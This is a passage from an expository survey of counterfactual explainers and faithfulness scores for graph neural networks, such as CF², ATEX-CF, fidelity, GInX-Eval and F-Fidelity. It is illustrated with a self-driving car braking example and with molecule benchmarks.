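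In the braking example, the explanation {p} has an L_f of 0. But the car still brakes when p is removed, so L_c is 1.5 and the total is 1 + 0.6·λ. The explanation {p, v} has no penalty and a total of 2, which is lower whenever λ is above about 1.7. The experiments used λ values from 20 to 1,000. CF² therefore gives both reasons, while GNNExplainer gives only one. But CF² would give the same answer for the stricter model, so the engineer still has to delete p and v separately to learn whether each was enough on its own.

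Tan and colleagues tested the method on 2,301 molecules, chosen so that one group of atoms (a nitro group on a benzene ring) fully separates the mutagenic ones from the rest:

| Method | Removing the explanation changes the prediction | The explanation alone preserves it | Average size in edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF-GNNExplainer | 96% | 7% | 7.7 |
| GNNExplainer | 72% | 97% | 15 |
| CF² | 97% | 100% | 15 |

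CF² optimises the two quantities in the middle columns, so its high scores there are expected. Its explanations covered nearly half of an average molecule, and about a third of their edges lay outside the decisive group. On another dataset, which contains compounds tested against lung cancer, only 64% of its explanations preserved the prediction. The contrast between the other two methods is more informative because it shows that a good counterfactual may reveal little about what is sufficient for the prediction.

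### Adding edges and changing features

Deletions cannot explain a decision that depends on something missing. *ATEX-CF* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that approves a loan if the applicant's income is above 5 and she has more than three connections in a social network. Alice has an income of 6 but only three connections, so the model rejects her. Deleting edges only takes her further from approval. The same problem arises when a model detects nothing on the road and the car fails to brake. No deletion will make the car brake, and an investigator wants to know what the model would have had to detect for it to do so.

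A deletion mask cannot add a missing edge because it multiplies each edge by a weight, and a missing edge stays at 0 whatever the weight. XPlore, a method by De Sanctis and colleagues, removes this limit. It assigns every pair of nodes a number that starts at 1 if the edge exists and 0 if it doesn't, plus a little random noise. Gradient descent can then raise or lower each number. The same search also adjusts factors that multiply each node's features.

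The gain from each type of change varied between datasets. For mutagenic molecules, CF-GNNExplainer found counterfactuals in 10% of cases. XPlore found them in 46% when it could also add edges and in 68% when it could change features too. For a set of proteins the figures were 16%, 17% and 65%, so there the added edges contributed almost nothing. (CF-GNNExplainer was at a disadvantage in this comparison, since its designers built it for single nodes and not for whole graphs.)

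However, XPlore's explanations generally contain many edits, as De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge. They defend this on the grounds that the resulting graphs still resemble the originals by a measure of overall similarity, but an engineer would learn little from a traffic scene with dozens of altered relations. In the published procedure, any value of 0 or more counts as an edge. Taken literally, the random noise therefore switches on about half of all missing edges before the search begins. XPlore also changes features by multiplying them, so a zero stays zero. For a car with a recorded speed of 0, it could not find the counterfactual "if the car ahead had been moving".

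ATEX-CF keeps the number of changes small. It considers deleting existing edges near the node and adding new edges proposed by an algorithm for attacking GNNs. It gives each candidate edge a score between −1 and 1, adds those above 0.5, deletes those below −0.5, and allows at most five changes by default. It then drops any unnecessary changes. In one experiment on a citation network, Zhang and colleagues varied how much each addition counted toward a fixed budget. When additions and deletions counted equally, the method changed 70% of predictions with fewer than two edits on average. When a single addition exceeded the whole budget, leaving only deletions, it changed 42%.

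*A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a third approach, DR-CFGNN. It uses SubgraphX to find the part of the graph that supports the prediction and deletes a few edges there. It then adds edges suggested by a link predictor, a network trained to estimate which connections are missing from a graph. DR-CFGNN found counterfactuals for about 80% of molecules in a dataset labelled by whether they can enter the brain from the blood, with an average of three edits.

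### Six explainers compared

The comparative study by Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias, published in September 2026, covered six explainers on seven datasets for classifying whole graphs and four for classifying nodes. The data were molecules, sentences, citation networks and artificial graphs. Apart from CF-GNNExplainer and CF², the study included D4Explainer and RSGG-CE, which use generative models to produce new graphs, GIST, which borrows a technique for transferring the style of one image to another, and GCFExplainer, which looks for changes that work across many graphs. The baseline tried all combinations of up to two deletions and two additions until one worked or time ran out. These are the results for the molecules that may or may not enter the brain:

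| Method | Molecules with a counterfactual | Average number of edits | Seconds per molecule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF² | 22% | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| RSGG-CE | 34% | 4.7 | 0.6 |
| GIST | 38% | 28.0 | 0.1 |
| Exhaustive search | 65% | 1.6 | 43.4 |
| D4Explainer | 90% | 10.5 | 6.9 |
| GCFExplainer | 100% | 16.8 | 11.4 |

The average molecule has about 25 bonds, and GIST made more edits than that. D4Explainer and GCFExplainer succeeded more often than the others, but a chemist would struggle to interpret ten or seventeen changes as a reason. Plain search beat three of the specialised methods on both coverage and size, which suggests that many predictions have a small counterfactual that those methods miss. Plain search was also by far the slowest to run. D4Explainer took almost 31 hours to train on the largest set of sentences, compared with 14 seconds for RSGG-CE.

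Villia and colleagues also measured how often the edits touched the right part of the graph, using artificial graphs in which one pattern determines the class. Between 59% and 97% of CF²'s edits touched that pattern, depending on the dataset. For RSGG-CE the share was never above 32%, even though it found counterfactuals for at least 76% of those graphs. A method can evidently change many predictions while making most of its edits outside the pattern that determines the class.

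The older deletion method, CF-GNNExplainer, worked well for predictions about single nodes, which are closer to forecasting one focal agent. It found a counterfactual for every node on three of the four datasets, with fewer than three deletions on average. D4Explainer has no results on the two real citation networks.

No explainer came first on every measure, and the figures vary between studies. On the same set of molecules, De Sanctis and colleagues report a success rate of 21% for D4Explainer instead of 90%. Villia and colleagues left out graphs that have several types of node and graphs that change over time. Traffic scenes have both features, so the ranking may not carry over to driving.

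### Could the changed scene exist?

Deleting an edge can produce a graph that matches no traffic scene. If a method deletes the edge in XHGP's graph between a car and a pedestrian standing 5 m in front of it, the graph still contains the pedestrian but no longer relates her to the car. The training data contained no such graph, so the model's output for it may be a poor guide to how the model behaves on real streets.

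The objection is weaker when all of a pedestrian's edges are removed at once. Her only edges in XHGP lead to vehicles, so without them no message from her can reach the forecast, and the model computes exactly what it would if she were absent. In the braking example, each road user has only one edge, and the counterfactual describes an ordinary road with only a parked car. But if another driver had slowed down for the pedestrian, his recorded speed would still drop after her removal, with no visible reason in the scene.

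Changes to features must also be consistent with each other. For example, if the speeds in a vehicle's history are set to 0 while its positions keep advancing, the speeds contradict the positions.

Some of the newer methods discourage unlikely changes. ATEX-CF penalises changes in a node's number of edges, dividing each change by one plus the original number. A pedestrian who goes from one edge to two adds 0.5 to this penalty, while a lane segment that goes from 32 to 33 adds only 0.03. A second penalty covers changes in how closely a node's neighbours are connected to each other. These penalties keep the graph statistically normal, but they would not stop the method from linking a pedestrian to a car 60 m away. DR-CFGNN lets the user label impossible edges as absent when training the link predictor, which makes those edges less likely to appear but does not rule them out.

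A more reliable remedy is to change the scene and then rebuild the graph from it. The engineer searches over which road users are present, where they are and how fast they move, and the usual rules determine the edges. The engineer can then measure the change in metres, as in "the car would have kept going if the pedestrian had stood 3 m further from the kerb". Carrasco Limeros and colleagues took a step towards this by inserting and removing whole road users in XHGP. However, moving a pedestrian from 19.9 m to 20.1 m takes her past XHGP's 20 m limit for edges, and that alone can change the forecast.

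A graph that could not describe a real scene still has some use, because cutting a single message shows whether the model's computation depends on it. But a crash investigator who wants to say what would have prevented the collision needs a scene that could have occurred.

### Is it a reason or a weakness?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. An attacker on a GNN looks for a few edge changes that increase the model's error, and the search for a counterfactual is almost the same. Zhang and colleagues use this similarity by taking candidate edges from an attack algorithm. The similarity also means that a counterfactual may expose a flaw in the model without showing why it normally decides as it does.

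Lucic and colleagues argue that adversarial examples are meant to fool the model, while counterfactual explanations are meant to explain it. This distinction doesn't help much, because either search could produce the same altered graph. Their accuracy figures are better evidence, since the deleted edges nearly always belonged to the pattern that defined the class. But this check requires a known right answer, which is available for artificial graphs but usually not for traffic scenes.

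De Sanctis and colleagues give an example of the problem from a dataset of trees, which contain no closed loops, and graphs with loops. CF-GNNExplainer found edges whose deletion made the model classify trees as graphs with loops. Deleting edges can never create a loop, so the model was wrong about each of these counterfactuals. De Sanctis and colleagues say their own method reduces such effects but does not eliminate them.

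An engineer can often tell whether a counterfactual reveals a sensible reason or a weakness by checking whether the correct decision changes along with the model's. If the pedestrian and the stopped vehicle both disappear, a careful driver would also keep going, so the counterfactual points to a sensible reason for braking. If the model stops braking because the pedestrian stands 5 cm further left, the correct decision is still to brake. That counterfactual is faithful to the model but reveals a dangerous weakness. Finding such a weakness before release is arguably more useful than confirming that the car brakes for pedestrians, though it calls for a different response, such as further training on slightly altered scenes.

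Another check is to alter the graph slightly and see whether the counterfactual still holds. In their paper on DR-CFGNN, Villia and colleagues altered 4% of the edges and slightly changed the features of 4% of the nodes, which typically affected only one edge or node, without changing the original prediction. No explainer that works on individual graphs reliably kept its counterfactuals valid across the datasets. When RSGG-CE explained the altered graphs, its new edits overlapped with the old ones by only 4% to 7%. In a traffic scene, the engineer could create several versions by shifting every road user a few centimetres, within the error of the sensors, and repeat the test on each. If removing p and v stops the braking in all of them, she can treat p and v as the reasons for it. If it works in only a few, the original scene was probably so close to the decision boundary that almost any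 change would have changed the decision.

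## How is the faithfulness of an explanation scored?

Researchers mainly score explanations by changing the input and measuring how the model's output responds, or by comparing the explanation with one known to be correct. Changing the input requires only the trained model, so an engineer can do it for any traffic scene. Comparison requires data with known correct explanations, and most such data are artificial.

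### Remove the explanation, or keep nothing else

Yuan and colleagues give the usual formulas for a set of N graphs:

Fidelity+ = (1/N) · Σ [P(y_i | G_i) − P(y_i | G_i without the explanation)]

Fidelity− = (1/N) · Σ [P(y_i | G_i) − P(y_i | the explanation alone)]

Here y_i is the class that the model predicts for the full graph G_i, and P is the probability it gives to that class. Fidelity+ measures how much this probability falls when the explanation is removed, so higher is better. Fidelity− measures how much it falls when only the explanation is kept, so lower is better. Suppose a model gives braking a probability of 0.9 in the full scene, 0.3 without the pedestrian, and 0.8 when the pedestrian is the only other road user left. For that scene, the pedestrian has a Fidelity+ of 0.6 and a Fidelity− of 0.1.

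A decision-based version counts how often the predicted class changes. It is coarser, since a drop in the predicted class's probability from 0.9 to 0.51 counts as no change. Kakkad and colleagues call the decision-based Fidelity+ the probability of necessity, and 1 minus the decision-based Fidelity− the probability of sufficiency.

*GraphFramEx* (Amara, Ying and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between explaining the model and explaining the phenomenon. Fidelity scores for the phenomenon compare predictions with the true label instead of the model's original prediction, so the two kinds of score can disagree. Suppose a model forecasts a left turn, switches to a right turn when the explanation is removed, and the car actually went straight. The model-based Fidelity+ is 1 because the forecast changed, while the label-based Fidelity+ is 0 because both forecasts were wrong. Only the model-based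 version measures faithfulness. For a predictor that outputs paths, the distance D between two forecasts can replace the difference in probability.

In the braking example, with the decision-based scores, four explanations give these results:

| Explanation | Fidelity+ | Fidelity− | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| {p} | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| {p, v} | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| {k} | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| {p, v, k} | 1 | 0 | 0 |

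An engineer needs both Fidelity+ and Fidelity− to see that {k} is irrelevant, {p} is one of several sufficient reasons to brake, and {p, v} includes all of them. The self-driving car still brakes when either the pedestrian or the parked car is removed, so Fidelity+ alone cannot distinguish between the two. Fidelity− alone cannot distinguish {p} from {p, v}, because each set is enough to cause braking.

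Li, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, interpret a high Fidelity+ as necessity and a low Fidelity− as sufficiency. These interpretations apply to the explanation as a whole, so the pair {p, v} has a Fidelity+ of 1 although neither road user is necessary by itself. For the stricter model that brakes only when both are present, the pair scores the same, but {p} scores 1 on both measures because removing the pedestrian stops the braking and the pedestrian alone does not cause it.

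### Why explanations must be the same size

The last row of the table shows a way to get perfect fidelity without explaining anything, which is to present the whole scene. Sparsity exposes this. It is the average share of the input that the explanation leaves out:

Sparsity = (1/N) · Σ (1 − |m_i| / |M_i|)

where |m_i| is the number of elements in the explanation and |M_i| the number in the graph. (Both surveys describe sparsity in words as the fraction selected, but their formula gives the fraction left out.)

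Larger explanations usually score better on both kinds of fidelity. If one method may select two road users and another only one, {p, v} scores higher than {p}, even though no other explanation of that size is better than {p}. The comparison is fair when both methods are held to a sparsity of 2/3, where {p} and {v} tie and both score higher than {k}.

Yuan and colleagues recommend that every method select the same percentage of the input. Amara and colleagues prefer a fixed number of edges, because a person can take in only a limited number. Ten per cent of a traffic graph with 300 edges is 30 edges, which is a lot to read. But if only three edges matter and the fixed number is ten, every method has to add seven that don't.

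### Putting it into one number

Amara and colleagues proposed the characterization score, which combines the two measures. With equal weights, it is

2 · Fidelity+ · (1 − Fidelity−) / [Fidelity+ + (1 − Fidelity−)]

The characterization score is the harmonic mean of the removal and keeping scores, so it stays close to the lower of the two. In the comparison by Tan and colleagues described earlier, CF-GNNExplainer scored 96% for removal and 7% for keeping, which gives a characterization score of 0.13, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.52. GNNExplainer scored 72% and 97%, which gives a characterization score of 0.83.

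The combined score loses information when a decision has several sufficient reasons. {p} gets 0 because its Fidelity+ is 0. For {k} the formula gives 0/0, which software would normally report as 0 or as an error. If it reports 0, the correct but partial explanation {p} gets the same score as the parked car {k}, so the two separate numbers should always accompany the combined one.

Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, use a different measure, based on the model's whole output:

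Unfaithfulness = 1 − exp(−KL(P ‖ Q)), with KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_c P_c · ln(P_c / Q_c)

P is the set of probabilities for all classes given the full graph, and Q is the same set when the input keeps only the features the explanation ranks highest. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL is zero when P and Q are identical and grows without limit as they differ more. Unfaithfulness correspondingly rises from 0 towards 1, so lower is better.

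Unfaithfulness differs from Fidelity− when the explanation alone makes the model more confident than the full scene does. Suppose braking has a probability of 0.9 in the full scene. If the explanation alone gives 0.6, Fidelity− is 0.3 and unfaithfulness is 0.20. If it gives 0.99, unfaithfulness is 0.13, but Fidelity− is −0.09, which looks better than the 0 that a perfect match would get. An explanation that leaves out a green light could produce such a result. Negative values can also cancel positive ones when Fidelity− is averaged over many scenes. But unfaithfulness tests only what happens when the explanation is kept. In the braking example, {p} and {p, v} both get 0, so the measure cannot show that {p} leaves out a second reason.

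### One name for opposite tests

Papers name these measures differently. Jena and colleagues reverse the names used here, calling the test that keeps only the important nodes "Fidelity-plus" and the test that removes them "Fidelity-minus". They also reverse the sign of Fidelity-plus by subtracting the original probability from the new one. They describe a low Fidelity-minus as good because it means that removing the important nodes changes the prediction substantially, but under their formula a substantial drop in probability gives a high value. Kakkad and colleagues call the test that keeps only the explanation "fidelity", with no plus or minus.

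Copying a fidelity score from one paper into another paper's table can therefore make the best method look like the worst. A metric's formula is a safer guide than its name, and fidelity scores published without a formula are nearly useless for comparison.

### Comparing with a known answer

Researchers create a known answer by planting a small pattern, called a motif, in an artificial graph and letting it determine the label. Yuan and colleagues describe the most common datasets. In BA-Shapes, five-node "houses" are attached to a random graph of 300 nodes, and a GNN must predict whether each node belongs to a house and, if so, its position in the house. In BA-2Motifs, each of 800 graphs contains either a house or a ring of five nodes, and the GNN must predict which one. All nodes have identical features, so the model can use only the connections between them.

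Explanations for molecules can be checked against known chemistry, such as the nitrogen groups on carbon rings that can make molecules in the MUTAG dataset mutagenic. Driving has no equivalent. Some studies use people's judgements of which road users matter, but these measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

Agarwal and colleagues score the overlap between the explanation and the known answer with the Jaccard index:

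Accuracy = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP counts the elements in both the explanation and the answer, FP those only in the explanation, and FN those only in the answer. A house has six edges. If an explainer selects six edges and four belong to the house, its score is 4 / (4 + 2 + 2), or 0.5. When a graph has several valid answers, such as two nitrogen groups, the score comes from the one that best matches the explanation.

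Which explanation scores higher can depend on how the benchmark's designer writes down the valid answers. If the braking example has two valid answers, {p} and {v}, then {p} scores 1 and {p, v} scores 0.5. If the only valid answer is {p, v}, then {p} scores 0.5 and {p, v} scores 1.

### What if the model ignores the planted motif?

*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber et al., 2021) raises the more basic objection that a model may not use the planted motif to make its prediction, even though the motif determines the label. Suppose a simulator generates scenes in which cars brake for pedestrians, and every scene happens to include a stopped vehicle nearby. A GNN could learn to predict braking from the stopped vehicle alone. A faithful explainer would then highlight the vehicle and score 0, while a program that always highlights the nearest pedestrian, without consulting the model,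 would get full marks.

BA-2Motifs could have a similar flaw. Its house motif has six edges and its ring motif has five, so a model could separate the classes by counting edges if the random graphs around the motifs all have the same number of edges. Every edge would then contribute equally to the prediction, and an explanation that highlighted only the house would be unfaithful.

Yuan and colleagues accept that a trained GNN may not have learned the intended rule, but they consider the motifs a reasonable approximation to the right answer. That is fair when the model is accurate and no shortcut exists. High accuracy alone isn't enough, because a model can also achieve it by using a shortcut that works throughout the data.

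Agarwal and colleagues discuss three problems that Faber and colleagues identified. When evidence is redundant, the model may use one motif while the benchmark counts another as correct. If the model predicts poorly, it may not have learned the motif at all. And sometimes a trivial method finds the motif without using the model. Amara and colleagues' tests provide good evidence for the last problem, since personalized PageRank performed best on the older artificial datasets. This method ranks nodes by how often a random walk visits them if it keeps restarting from the node being explained. It uses the graph but none of the model's weights, so its ranking doesn't depend on what the model computed. It does well because the motif is usually right next to the node being explained.

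In one of several attempts to repair the benchmarks, Faber and colleagues built three new ones, called infection, community and saturation. The infection task that He and Mishne used, described earlier, shows the principle. A model can hardly count the steps to the nearest infected node without using the path to it, and testing only nodes with one shortest path removes redundant evidence. Amara and colleagues report that, of the evaluations they reviewed, only the one with these new benchmarks ranked explainers consistently with results on real data.

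Agarwal and colleagues wrote ShapeGGen, part of their GraphXAI library of datasets, explainers and scores. It generates graphs with known explanations and lets the user set the size of the motifs, how similar neighbouring nodes are, and how many node features carry information. They say ShapeGGen avoids all three problems. It can greatly reduce redundant and trivial answers in the data, but no generator can guarantee which rule a particular network learns.

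Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, made it harder for models to rely on shortcuts. They created each negative example from a positive one by deleting a single edge from every triangle or pentagon, so the two classes differ in little else. They also trained some models with a penalty on the gradients of nodes outside the planted motif, which pushes the model to rely on the motif. For these models, an explainer's score against the motif is a better measure of faithfulness.

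Their main proposal doesn't require knowing in advance which nodes are relevant. They train a new GNN with the same kind of penalty, but let an explainer choose the relevant nodes, and then test the GNN on data unlike its training data, such as heavier molecules. The explainer's score is the percentage by which this GNN's accuracy exceeds that of an ordinary GNN. If the ordinary GNN is 70% accurate on the new data and the guided one is 77% accurate, the score is 10%. They trained 11,200 models with eight explainers to test this scoring method.

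This score is higher for explanations that identify what determines the label in the world, so it is a poor measure of faithfulness to a flawed model. If a trajectory predictor relies on a parked van, a faithful explanation highlights the van. Training a new model to concentrate on vans will make it worse, so the explainer gets a lower score even though it found the fault the engineer was looking for.

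### Does any explainer reliably beat chance?

The comparison by Yuan and colleagues described earlier covered seven explainers and six datasets, at a sparsity of 0.7. On Fidelity−, only DeepLift, a method from image recognition, did worse than random, and only on one dataset. On Fidelity+, five of the seven explainers did worse than random on at least one dataset. The exceptions were SubgraphX and Grad-CAM, but Grad-CAM could run on only five of the datasets.

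The results on BA-2Motifs show how far the two scores can diverge. The last column applies the characterization formula to the published figures.

| Method | Fidelity+ | Fidelity− | Characterization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| PGExplainer | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| SubgraphX | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.90 |

PGExplainer had the best Fidelity− of all seven methods but a Fidelity+ far below random. It may have found one sufficient reason and left another in place, like {p} in the braking example. The score could also be unreliable, because removing parts of a graph can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) reports that on this dataset Fidelity+ was highest after half the edges had been deleted from the correct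 explanation.

Agarwal and colleagues tested eight explainers and three kinds of random explanation on ShapeGGen graphs and molecules. No method did well on everything. SubgraphX did best on average on tasks about single nodes, and its explanations were about two and a half times as accurate as those of the other methods and 65% less unfaithful. This independently supports the result of Yuan and colleagues. For node features, however, the best method was the plain gradient, and its unfaithfulness was only 0.001 better than random. This is discouraging for engineers who need to know whether a pedestrian's speed or position affected a decision.

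Explanations were also less faithful when the correct explanation was a larger motif. Average unfaithfulness across all eight explainers was 0.75 when the motif was a house and about 60% lower when it was a triangle. In a driving scene, a queue of cars at a junction is a large motif.

Stability, another common score, can point in the opposite direction from accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues measure instability as the largest distance between the explanation of a graph and the explanations of slightly altered copies for which the model behaves the same:

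Instability = max D(M, M′), where D is the cosine distance between two explanations

PGExplainer was the most stable method in their tests. In a similar test by Yuan and colleagues on BA-Shapes, the ranking of five explainers by stability was the exact reverse of their ranking by accuracy. An explainer that always highlights the same thing is perfectly stable but gives the engineer no information. Li and colleagues describe a sanity check that helps catch this by comparing explanations of the trained model with those of an untrained copy with random weights. If the two are similar, the explanations cannot depend much on what the model learned.

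*Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task* (Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov, March 2026) examines a problem for which network theory seems to supply the answer. The study trained GCNs, GATs and GINs to distinguish two kinds of random graph with 300 nodes. In Erdős–Rényi graphs, links join nodes at random. In Barabási–Albert graphs, each new node is more likely to link to nodes that already have many links, which creates a few hubs. Every node had four features: its degree, the average degree of its neighbours, its clustering coefficient (the share of pairs of its neighbours that are linked) and its core number (the largest k for which it belongs to a group where every node has at least k links within the group).

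All models reached 100% accuracy. Since the two kinds of graph differ mainly in their degree distributions, Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov expected GNNExplainer to rank degree first. But for nearly all the GCNs and GATs, it ranked neighbour degree or core number at least as high as degree. The importance scores also changed with the number of layers, the size of the network and the random seed used to initialise the model. The same happened with randomised versions of four real networks, including the Internet and US airports, where the models again reached 100% accuracy. Only the low importance of clustering in the first task was both expected and consistent.

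The mismatch with theory is weaker evidence against GNNExplainer than it looks, for the reason Faber and colleagues gave. If each new node in a Barabási–Albert graph brings three links, as the study's settings imply, no node can have a core number above 3, because if nodes are removed in reverse order of arrival, each has at most three links left when it is removed. An Erdős–Rényi graph with as many links usually has many nodes with a core number of 4. A model could therefore classify these graphs very well from core numbers, and an explanation that identified them as important would then be correct. Neighbour degree is also informative, because hubs are neighbours of many nodes.

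The variation between seeds is more worrying, but Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov acknowledge that it could arise either because the retrained models rely on different features or because GNNExplainer is unstable. Running GNNExplainer several times on one unchanged model would help to separate these causes. The study also included no other explainer and no random baseline, so it cannot show whether GNNExplainer's rankings were better than chance.

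## Can a faithfulness score itself mislead?

Both fidelity scores come from running the model on a graph with parts missing. If the training data contained nothing like that graph, the prediction may change because the input is unfamiliar, whether or not the missing parts mattered. This mismatch between training and test inputs, called a distribution shift, can make a fidelity score too high or too low.

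For example, to measure the Fidelity− of a pedestrian in an XHGP graph, an engineer keeps the pedestrian and the vehicles her messages pass through and removes everything else, including the lanes. XHGP was trained on graphs in which the focal agent connects to every lane in the area, so it did not learn what to forecast without lanes. If the forecast jumps by 10 m, the pedestrian gets a bad score even if she was the reason for braking. Fidelity+ can err the other way, because removing 30 irrelevant lane edges may change the forecast more than removing the pedestrian, which gives the lanes a better score.

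Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) show the effect with molecules in *GInX-Eval*. They gave a trained GIN only the parts that make molecules toxic. The model classified these fragments as non-toxic, and the numbers it computed for them were closer to those for non-toxic molecules. The explanations were chemically correct, but the model had been trained only on whole molecules.

They also ran a cleaner test on artificial graphs that contain either a house or a grid. They deleted edges outside these motifs first, so the information that determines the class stayed in place. The model still became less accurate. Lost information cannot explain that drop, so the reduced graphs themselves must have caused it.

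### Retraining on the reduced graphs

GInX-Eval addresses this problem by letting the model adapt to missing edges. It removes the 10% of edges that an explainer ranks highest from every training and test graph, continues the model's training on the reduced training graphs (fine-tuning), and measures accuracy on the reduced test graphs. It repeats this for 20%, 30% and so on up to 90%. The score at each level is 1 minus the accuracy, so a high score means the removed edges held information the model could not replace.

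On the house-and-grid graphs this worked as intended. After fine-tuning, deleting irrelevant edges no longer reduced accuracy, while deleting the motifs reduced it sharply.

The results for real explainers contradict the earlier comparisons by Yuan and colleagues and by Agarwal and colleagues. Edges chosen at random were more informative than those chosen by Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients or PGExplainer, and GNNExplainer was among the better methods. However, on all but one of the datasets with a known answer, removing random edges also did about as much damage as removing the correct explanation. This is unsurprising for small motifs, since deleting 30% of edges at random removes at least one edge of a six-edge house in 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%, of cases. An explainer that scores no better than chance on these datasets may therefore still be good.

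Amara and colleagues acknowledge a related problem caused by redundancy. If several edges carry the same information, accuracy can stay level until the last one is removed, then fall suddenly.

A more basic weakness of GInX-Eval is that its fine-tuning changes the model being explained. Suppose a model brakes only because of a parked van, and a faithful explainer ranks the van first. GInX-Eval removes the van from every scene and continues training, and the model learns to brake for pedestrians instead. Accuracy hardly falls, so the explainer gets a low score for a correct explanation. The score measures whether the van held task information that the model could not learn to get from the rest of the scene, but a crash investigator wants to know what the original model used.

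Retraining can also make a score misleading, because the pattern of what was removed can itself reveal the class. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in ROAR, the image method on which GInX-Eval builds. For example, if an explainer removes pedestrian edges from braking scenes and lane edges from all others, the retrained model can learn that missing lane edges mean "drive on". Accuracy then stays high even though the explainer removed everything that mattered.

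Finally, GInX-Eval needs a separate round of fine-tuning for each explainer at each level, so twelve explainers and nine levels require 108 rounds for one model on one dataset. Amara and colleagues therefore recommend it for checking other metrics and published "correct" explanations, not for routine use.

### Removing a little at a time

Robust Fidelity leaves the model alone and makes smaller changes to the graph. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* defines its two scores as

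Robust Fidelity+ = average of [P(y | G) − P(y | G without a random share α₁ of the explanation)]

Robust Fidelity− = average of [P(y | G) − P(y | the explanation plus a random share α₂ of the rest)]

The experiments used α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.9 and averaged over 50 random draws. Each draw therefore removes about a tenth of the explanation in the first score and about a tenth of everything else in the second. Setting α₁ to 1 and α₂ to 0 produces the ordinary scores. With α₁ = 0 and α₂ = 1, the draws remove nothing, so there is no distribution shift, but every explanation scores 0.

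To test the scores, the study damaged known correct explanations by dropping some of their edges and adding wrong ones. A good Fidelity+ should fall steadily as the damage grows, which corresponds to a rank correlation of −1:

| Dataset | GCN, ordinary | GCN, robust | GIN, ordinary | GIN, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.10 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
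| BA-2Motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 | −0.84 | −1.00 |
| MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Ordinary Fidelity+ had the wrong sign in half of the eight cases. The robust version was almost perfect in seven of them, but ranked the explanations in exactly the reverse order for the GIN on Tree-Grid. The study suggests that the GIN may have generalised poorly on that task, which would make it a bad basis for any score. The test also assumes that the trained models use the planted motifs, which Faber and colleagues showed is not guaranteed.

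Small removals are a poor way to detect redundant reasons. In the braking example, the explanation {p, v} has an ordinary Fidelity+ of 1, because the car drives on when both the pedestrian and the stopped vehicle are removed. If each edge is cut with probability α₁ = 0.1, only 1% of draws are expected to cut both, so the expected score is 0.01. With 50 draws, there is a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, chance that none cuts both, and the correct explanation then scores 0, the same as the parked car. Increasing α₁ to 0.5 raises the expected score to 0.25 but also reintroduces some of the distribution shift.

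Robust Fidelity doesn't solve the problem of size either, since a method that selects the whole graph still scores well.

### Fine-tuning on random gaps

Zheng and colleagues see two further weaknesses in Robust Fidelity. Some models give unreliable outputs after even a slight change, and a fixed share of a very large explanation can still be a lot to remove. Their method, F-Fidelity, fine-tunes a copy of the model on inputs with randomly chosen parts removed, up to a share β of the whole input. It then scores explanations on this copy, again removing parts at random and never more than the share β. The parts removed during fine-tuning don't depend on any explainer, so they can't leak its choices, and the same copy can be used to score every explainer.

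They tested F-Fidelity much as the earlier study had tested Robust Fidelity, by adding increasing noise to reasonable explanations and checking whether each score recovered the order. A correlation of −1 is again ideal. For Grad-CAM explanations on one set of images, the correlations were 0.81 for ordinary Fidelity+, 0.99 for ROAR, 0.20 for Robust Fidelity and −0.60 for F-Fidelity. ROAR, the retraining method, thus ranked the explanations almost exactly backwards, and F-Fidelity, the best of the four, was still some way from ideal. On a second set of images, both Robust Fidelity and F-Fidelity reached −1.

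F-Fidelity can also help find the right size for an explanation. Suppose 10 of a graph's 100 edges matter equally and an explainer ranks them first. The evaluation removes half of the explanation's edges, up to a maximum of 5. From a 4-edge explanation it removes 2 edges that matter, and from a 10-edge explanation it removes 5. From a 20-edge explanation it still removes 5, but on average only 2.5 of them matter. The score therefore peaks at 10, the true size. Zheng and colleagues prove a general version of this for explainers that rank elements by their Shapley values. This requires the ranking to be right, which is usually in doubt.

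The experiments covered images, time series and text, so the results may not carry over to graphs. F-Fidelity also scores a fine-tuned copy of the model, which may base its decisions on different inputs than the original does. If the original brakes only for the pedestrian, a copy trained on scenes where the pedestrian is sometimes missing may learn to brake for the stopped vehicle as well. If it does, removing the pedestrian no longer changes the copy's decision, and the correct explanation of the original gets a Fidelity+ of 0.

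A manufacturer could avoid this by training the predictor with random gaps in its input from the start and putting that same model in the car. The engineer would then score the model the car uses. Real sensors also miss road users, so this training might make the predictor more robust, but the manufacturer would have to test it for any loss of accuracy.

### Deleting an edge or silencing its message

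Even without distribution shift, "removing an edge" can mean two things. In *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) distinguish structural deletion from message suppression. Structural deletion takes the edge out of the graph, and the model recalculates everything that depends on it, such as node degrees and attention weights. Message suppression keeps the edge and all the weights but sets the edge's message to zero.

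Averaging the messages in the braking example shows the difference. The pedestrian and the stopped vehicle each send 1 and the parked car sends 0, so the average is 2/3. Suppose the car brakes when the average is 0.8 or above.

| Edges removed | Average after deletion | Average after silencing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2/3 | 2/3 | Do not brake |
| k | 1 | 2/3 | Brake only after deletion |
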